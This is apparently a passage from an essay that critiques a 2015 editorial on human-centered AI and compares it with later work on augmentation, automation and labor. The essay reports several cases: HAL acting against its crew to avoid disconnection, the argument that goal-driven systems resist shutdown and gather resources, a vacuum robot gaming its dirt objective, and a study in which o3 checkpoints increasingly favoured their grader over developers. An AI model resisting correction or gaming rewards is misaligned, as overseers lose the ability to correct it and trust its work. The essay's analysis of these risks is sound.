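Ford told Silicon Republic that HAL's design reflected AI's "old and misguided" ambition to create an artificial human. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel alongside Stanley Kubrick's film, attributed HAL's failure to conflicting requirements instead. In the novel (1968), HAL's designers built it to handle information without distorting or concealing anything. Mission planners then told HAL the true purpose of the voyage and ordered it to keep this from the two astronauts who were awake. HAL could not satisfy both requirements and began making mistakes. When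 the astronauts discussed disconnecting it, HAL set out to complete the mission without them. In the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's creator also blames the order to lie.

Ford has some support in the book. Clarke compares HAL's condition to a neurosis, says its discomfort at hiding the truth would be called guilt in a human, and has it act partly out of fear for its own existence. The film explains much less, and viewers who watch HAL plead for its life can easily conclude that it is too human. But Clarke also writes that HAL had pursued its mission "undistracted by the lusts and passions of organic life". A human officer with the same contradictory orders might have told the crew, refused, or put up with lying.

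The golem is also a poor example. Ford and colleagues write that "a computational Golem", meaning an artificial person, is not near. In one version of the Jewish legend, the rabbi's wife tells the golem to fetch water, and it floods the house because nobody told it when to stop. That golem is dangerous because it follows an instruction exactly, without the common sense a person would use.

Fiction is weak evidence about real machines. Novelists and screenwriters give their villains human motives because audiences find them interesting, so if most fictional AI is too human, storytelling may be the reason.

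### Danger from a badly chosen goal

The main objection to the editorial is that a machine can do harm without any human traits, by being good at pursuing a goal that its designers specified badly. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that if people use a machine they can't easily interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

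In the same special issue, on the two pages before the editorial, AI Magazine printed an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The ten names on it include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, both presidents of the association that publishes the magazine; and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. These were not the "pundits" or "futurist thinkers" whom Ford and his colleagues had in mind. They expected great benefits from AI and did not say that nobody should build it, but they asked for more research on making sure that increasingly capable systems do what people want.

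Near the end of the issue, an article of the same title by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark sets out what that research would involve. Some of it concerns near-term matters such as jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. The technical part has four headings. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification. Validity means making sure the specification describes what people want. Security means protecting the system from deliberate manipulation. Control means keeping the ability to correct a system after it starts to go wrong.

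Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner. If its goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again repeatedly. The designers should have made a clean floor the goal. This robot has no political ambition, and it is one of the "useful idiot savants" that Hayes and Ford wanted to own. The Tulane University article gives the Roomba as an example of harmless AI.

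A vacuum cleaner that behaves like this is only a nuisance, because its owner can switch it off. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, in their discussion of control, explain why that might not always work. A system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from finishing, including people who want to turn it off or change its goal. It only needs to be able to predict that it won't complete the task if it is switched off; it doesn't need to fear death or value its own existence. Money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for almost any task, so a capable enough system could also have reason to acquire them, and could therefore seem ambitious even if nobody designed it to be.

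Ford was in a good position to take this argument seriously. In his abstract for a talk at EMBC, a biomedical engineering conference (*Kenneth Ford, Ph.D*), he says that the laws of thought apply to any reasoner, human or machine, just as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing. If so, a general science of thinking should study whether any reasoner with a goal tends to protect its ability to pursue that goal. The 1995 footnote treats ambition as a human peculiarity but gives no argument for this.

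The objection also has weak points, because a case like the vacuum cleaner's would lead to catastrophe only under several further conditions. The system would have to plan well enough to foresee that people will correct it, have enough access to the world to prevent them, and pursue its goal so single-mindedly that it tries. People would also have to miss the warning signs. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked for research into these problems but did not predict that disaster was likely.

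The idea of a cognitive orthosis also offers a partial defense against dangerous AI. Eyeglasses have no goals, so they can't act on a bad one. A program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor, who then decides, has much less scope to act on a bad goal than one that treats patients by itself. If people built only orthoses, much of the danger Russell describes would go away, although people could still misuse them. This is a reason to build orthoses rather than autonomous agents, but the editorial only predicts that people will do so. That prediction gives nobody a reason to take precautions in case they don't.

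The editorial's word "teammates" raises a further difficulty, because a machine that deserves to be called a teammate, unlike a pair of glasses, could have different objectives from its user. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell discusses the suggestion that human-machine teams will remove the danger. He agrees that such teams are desirable, but points out that a team fails when its members have different objectives. A machine can be a good teammate only if its objectives already match those of the people it works with, so proposing teams highlights the problem but doesn't solve it.

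A machine doesn't have to resemble people to compete with them. Ford and colleagues mention John Henry, the railroad worker of American folklore who raced a steam-powered hammer, as an example of how people imagine themselves competing with machines. The hammer could do his job even though it was nothing like him.

### Whether the danger is too distant to matter

The claim that an artificial human is not near reassures only people who think the danger requires one. The comparison with flight suggests that AI could be dangerous without resembling a person. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, used the comparison to answer people who say that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. A skeptic could have said the same about birds in 1900, but engineers built aircraft within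 a few years, once engines were light and powerful enough, without first understanding birds. Kokotajlo argues that AI could likewise overtake people without anybody copying a brain, once there is enough computing power.

Ford himself said something similar to Silicon Republic: AI would probably go on advancing rapidly, and once people gave up mimicking birds, "we moved from the Wright Brothers to Neil Armstrong in less than one lifetime". If giving up imitation makes progress that fast, it also brings very powerful machines closer. Ford took rapid progress as good news, and it may be, but it is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that there is little to worry about yet.

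His later statement that nobody was trying to build a stand-alone reasoning machine "with human traits" has the same gap. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined the artificial general intelligence it hoped to create as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which doesn't mention human traits. Even if Ford was right that nobody was building HAL, some of the best-funded laboratories in the field were openly trying to build something that could replace most workers.

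They have since come much closer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models. A client who hands over a whole project and gets back professional work is using AI in place of a person, which is very different from using it to make everything a little bit smarter.

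These scores measure ability, not danger. Even the best agent failed most of the projects, and each project came with instructions from a client who could reject the result. An agent could complete every project and still accept correction. However, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year makes it much harder to dismiss the risks of autonomous systems as a distant problem.

Whether such systems acquire goals that nobody intended is a separate question. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested part of it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They studied reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a grader scores a model's attempts and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run with no safety training. They taught each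 version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward.

This is a small but real case of the problem that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described. OpenAI wanted a model that was good at its tasks, but the training also made the model more likely to favor the wishes of whatever was scoring it. The experiment is still far from a catastrophe. Favoring a grader's wishes is not an attempt to seize control. The researchers also introduced the conflicting beliefs themselves and studied only one run, which lacked the safety training that a company would normally add.

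Ford and his colleagues could reply that language models learn from human writing, so any bad motives they have may come from imitating people. That is a reasonable suspicion about some of the models' behavior, and it makes the "too human" claim more plausible for them than it was for most AI in 2015. But it doesn't explain this result very well, because the models' preference for the grader grew during reinforcement learning, which rewards a high score whether or not a human would have earned it the same way.

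## How later arguments for human-centered AI compare

The idea that computers should strengthen human thinking was more than fifty years old when the editorial appeared. Ford and colleagues credit Vannevar Bush with an early version. They don't mention J. C. R. Licklider or Douglas Engelbart, who turned the idea into a research program in the early 1960s.

Licklider, a psychologist who later ran the US defense office that funded much of early computing research, published *Man-Computer Symbiosis* in 1960. He had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his thinking time went into getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Unlike Ford and his colleagues, he allowed that the partnership might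 end, because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. He thought the partnership could last ten years or five hundred.

Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out his program in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as one system that engineers could improve, which is close to what Ford later called human-centered computing. His laboratory invented the computer mouse and showed it to the public in 1968, along with word processing, hypertext and videoconferencing. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) describes his deep influence on the computer scientist Alan Kay and on Steve Jobs of Apple.

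### The editorial's own influence

There is much less evidence that the 2015 editorial influenced anyone, and the clearest debt is to earlier work by Ford and Hayes. *A contribution to the theory and practice of cognitive prostheses*, by Neufeld, Callele and colleagues, applies their idea to a drawing tool. Anatomists make three-dimensional models by tracing an organ's outline through a stack of images. When the user drags the mouse near an edge, the tool snaps a line to it and colors the line blue for high confidence, white for moderate confidence and yellow for a guess. The user can correct mistakes as they happen, instead of hunting for them afterward, or go back to tracing by hand.

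Neufeld and colleagues also observed that the idea had not reached the AI mainstream. They suspected this was because nobody can show that such a tool works without spending a long time building it.

In *Smarter together* (2018), James Guszcza, who was Deloitte's chief data scientist in the United States, calls AI systems "cognitive prostheses" and compares algorithms to eyeglasses. These ideas resemble the editorial's, but the essay's notes don't cite Ford or his coauthors. For more on prostheses, the notes cite a 2017 essay that Guszcza wrote for Deloitte with Harvey Lewis and Peter Evans-Greenwood, which takes its history from Licklider and Engelbart. *Superminds, not substitutes* (Guszcza and Schwartz, 2020) doesn't cite the editorial either. Guszcza may have read the editorial, but shared influences could also explain the resemblance.

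The phrase "human-centered AI" is also weak evidence of influence, because people use it for many things. Guest collects several definitions, including one from IBM about systems that amplify people. IBM's definition sounds like the editorial, but similar wording doesn't establish that the editorial founded the movement.

### Who is in control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, came to human-centered AI by a different route. In his 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls his public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative based on their users' interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users understood and controlled.

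Like the editorial, he dislikes imitation, and he calls images of humanoid robots pretending to think "archaic and misguided". He adds that people must be able to anticipate what a machine will do and have meaningful control over it, because they are responsible for what they do with it. The editorial's standard of fit doesn't require this, since a program that quietly made all its user's decisions could fit that user very well.

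In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate scales, so designers can add automation without taking control away. A piano gives its player a great deal of control with almost no automation, and an airbag does the reverse. A digital camera is high on both, because it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment.

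Ford and his colleagues used the history of flight to argue against imitation, but Shneiderman wants to adopt aviation's safety practices. He proposes putting the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot, so that investigators can study failures and near misses.

The test is harder to apply to some other technologies than to a camera. In one of Shneiderman's examples, a robot clears the dinner table for an older person. He thinks this erodes the person's agency, and would prefer a small dishwasher built into or beside the table, so that people can slide their own plates in. That is a good solution for people who can lift a plate, but those who can't may have more control over their lives with the robot. Errors can also be harder to notice than they are in photography, where a bad picture is visible at once, because a person supervising an AI system that takes a thousand steps may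 see only the result.

Shneiderman disagrees with the editorial about whether AI should be a teammate. He thinks words like "teammate" and "partner" mislead designers, and he expects the best future systems to be "supertools", such as remotely operated drones and surgical devices. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) notes, as the editorial does, that humans are not in short supply, and concludes that AI should complement people. Unlike Shneiderman, it favors AI that works as a colleague, knows when to ask for help, and understands the strengths and weaknesses of the people it works with.

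Dietrich and colleagues also object to imitation on moral grounds, which the editorial does not. A machine with a human-like psychology might be able to suffer, so building one to do unpleasant work would amount to building a slave. This objection creates a problem for their own proposal, because they say that a good artificial colleague would need both intelligence and a psychology that includes a motive to be a team player.

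### Who has bargaining power

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is less concerned with how a machine treats its user than with what happens to people whose employers no longer need them. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that human-like AI could leave most people without economic or political power. The mechanism works like this:

1. An employer acquires a machine that can do what a worker does. The worker is now easier to replace, so the worker's labor is worth less.
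2. The worker's knowledge stops being a source of power. A company can't own what is in an employee's head, so it has to keep paying the employee and has some reason to listen. Once the knowledge is in software, the company can own it, copy it and sell it.
3. More of the company's income goes to the owners of the machines and less to wages.
4. The owners use their wealth to gain political influence, including over taxes and welfare.
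5. Everyone else comes to depend on income that the owners can cut, and has no leverage to stop them.

The economy could grow throughout this process. A government could in principle share the gains so that nobody was worse off, but the recipients could not make sure the payments continued. Brynjolfsson compares this to free trade, where economists recommended compensating the workers who lost out, but the winners went back on that part of the bargain once they had gained power.

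But when a machine helps a worker do something new, the employer still needs the worker. Someone driving a bulldozer can earn more than someone with a shovel. Brynjolfsson also thinks that augmentation creates more value in the long run. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, free pottery and machines to burn incense for the sick, but no modern medicine.

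Brynjolfsson, like Ford, Hayes, Glymour and Allen, wants AI researchers to stop aiming at the Turing test. But "Cognitive Orthoses" treats rivalry between people and machines mostly as a misunderstanding, while Brynjolfsson gives a reason to take it seriously even if AI never becomes superhuman or malicious.

Human likeness matters less to this argument than its title suggests. The first step requires a machine that can replace a worker, whether or not it works in a human way. A program that reads X-rays by a method no radiologist could follow weakens radiologists' position as much as one that imitates them.

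Augmenting one worker can hurt another. Satellite navigation lets newcomers drive passengers around London without spending years memorizing its streets, which hurts the taxi drivers who did. Automation can also help the workers it seems to threaten. Guszcza and Schwartz give the example of bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Brynjolfsson accepts that most technologies both replace and augment workers, depending on how people deploy them.

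He also offers reassurance that now looks dated. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found that machine learning could do at least some of the tasks in most of them, but not all of the tasks in any. The Remote Labor Index tests freelance projects, which involve less than a whole job, but its recent scores make that result harder to rely on.

### How closely a tool joins its user

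*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) comes closest to the editorial's idea of an orthosis. It calls for AI that is "more human-centered, but less human-like". It builds on a 1998 argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if the owner relies on it constantly.

They place AI systems on a scale according to how the systems work with a person, using translation as an example. Externalization is at one end, where someone hands over a novel and gets the whole translation back. Internalization is at the other, where the person learns from the machine's translations and can eventually translate without it. An extender lies between the two. Like the orthotic translator Nirenburg described, it works alongside the person throughout, and the result can be better than either would produce alone.

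They define an extender as something outside the head whose benefit disappears when the user no longer has it. This definition avoids a problem with the editorial's footnote because it doesn't depend on whether the user had the ability beforehand, so a telescope and a pair of reading glasses both count. A successful tutoring program, like the ones in the editorial's special issue, would not count, because the student keeps the benefit after the lessons stop.

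The definition also covers cases where the user ends up worse off than before having the tool. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call this atrophy, and studies of students and doctors suggest the worry is reasonable. They also warn of dependence and mental laziness, and of developers escaping responsibility for faulty tools because the user seems to be in charge. The editorial discusses none of these risks. Hernández-Orallo and Vold propose designing extenders that can be taken away without disabling the user.

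But they suspect that companies may have reasons to do the opposite. A business might profit from a tool that takes over its users' thinking faster than it benefits them, until the users lose control of the partnership.

### Whether developers and buyers will choose augmentation

The editorial predicts that computers will become amplifiers but doesn't discuss whether building them that way will be profitable. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gives the case for doubting this prediction in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. A tool AI provides information and leaves a person to act on it, while an agent AI acts for itself. Branwen expects agents to outcompete tools for two reasons.

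One reason AI agents may outcompete tools is that people are slow and expensive. If a person has to approve every step, a competitor who removes that person can act faster and more cheaply. The other reason is that a system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that takes whatever its designers give it. Even a company that wants only a tool may therefore find that the best one contains an agent.

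Chess supports part of this case, although supporters of augmentation often cite it for their own side. The 2017 Deloitte essay describes a 2005 tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who had more powerful machines, because the amateurs were better at directing theirs. Garry Kasparov concluded that a good process could matter more than a strong player or a strong computer. But chess programs kept improving, and a human partner now adds little or nothing to the best of them. The partnership turned out to be temporary, as Licklider had thought it might be. Most work, however, is less suited to automation than chess, which has fixed rules and a clear winner.

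Employers have their own reasons to prefer automation. Guszcza and Schwartz quote an account of the 2019 World Economic Forum in Davos in which executives who had once aimed to cut their workforce by 5% or 10% were asking whether they could manage with 1% of their people. Brynjolfsson points out that labor is the largest item in almost every company's budget. Replacing a person with a machine in a single task leaves the rest of the business unchanged, and managers can easily measure the savings. Using the same machine to create a new product may require reorganizing the whole company.

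Researchers have a similar incentive, because a task that people already do is known to be possible and makes a convenient student project. American tax law adds another incentive. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains, and a business with no employees pays no payroll tax.

Brynjolfsson would tax income from labor no more heavily than income from capital, and perhaps less. He also wants governments to support training, since a company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor. He wants researchers to adopt benchmarks that reward results people could not achieve alone. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made overlapping proposals in a 2023 policy memo, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* They called for more equal taxation of workers and machines, limits on workplace surveillance, and public funding for research on technology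 that complements workers. They also wanted a federal center of AI expertise to advise on which tools to use in publicly funded education and health care.

The last proposal is promising because governments pay for much of education and health care, and could create demand for tools that help teachers and nurses. Tax changes would probably do less. They could persuade employers to choose a worker over a machine when the two cost about the same, but they would not save a job that a machine could do for a hundredth of the salary. Still, asking companies to behave well without changing how much they earn by doing so is unlikely to achieve more, as Guszcza argued in an interview with Naudet (2022), *The pressing need to harness emerging technologies*.

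### How people divide the work

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports by the company that makes Claude, gives some evidence about what people choose in practice. Anthropic uses a language model to sort a sample of conversations into five patterns. It counts two of them as automation: the user hands over a task with little further involvement, or only passes back results such as error messages. It counts the other three as augmentation: the user works on a task together with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check the user's own work. These are the shares for people using Claude's own app:

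| Report | Augmentation | Automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | 57% | 43% |
| September 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| January 2026 | 52% | 45% |

These figures show no steady move toward automation. But the September 2025 report also covered businesses that had built Claude into their own software, and 77% of their use was automation. Some of this difference comes from the product, because a program that sends Claude an instruction and collects the answer doesn't need a conversation. If Branwen's argument is right, we would also expect more automation from buyers who are trying to save time and money.

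Anthropic's categories describe how a conversation goes but give little information about its effect on the person. If a student spends an hour asking Claude to improve an essay, the conversation counts as augmentation, even if Claude wrote the essay and the student learned nothing. Having Claude format a bibliography counts as automation, even for a novelist who still writes the novel. The figures also cover only one company's customers and don't record whether anyone lost a job.

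Even where automation is cheaper, it may spread slowly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on what the technology can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, automation will probably come first to work that is easy to check, where managers can also measure the savings most easily.

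A slow pace would give governments time to change taxes and institutions, and Kapoor and his colleagues urge institutional reform. But a slow pace alone would not favor augmentation, because a company can spend ten years reorganizing itself around machines that replace its staff.
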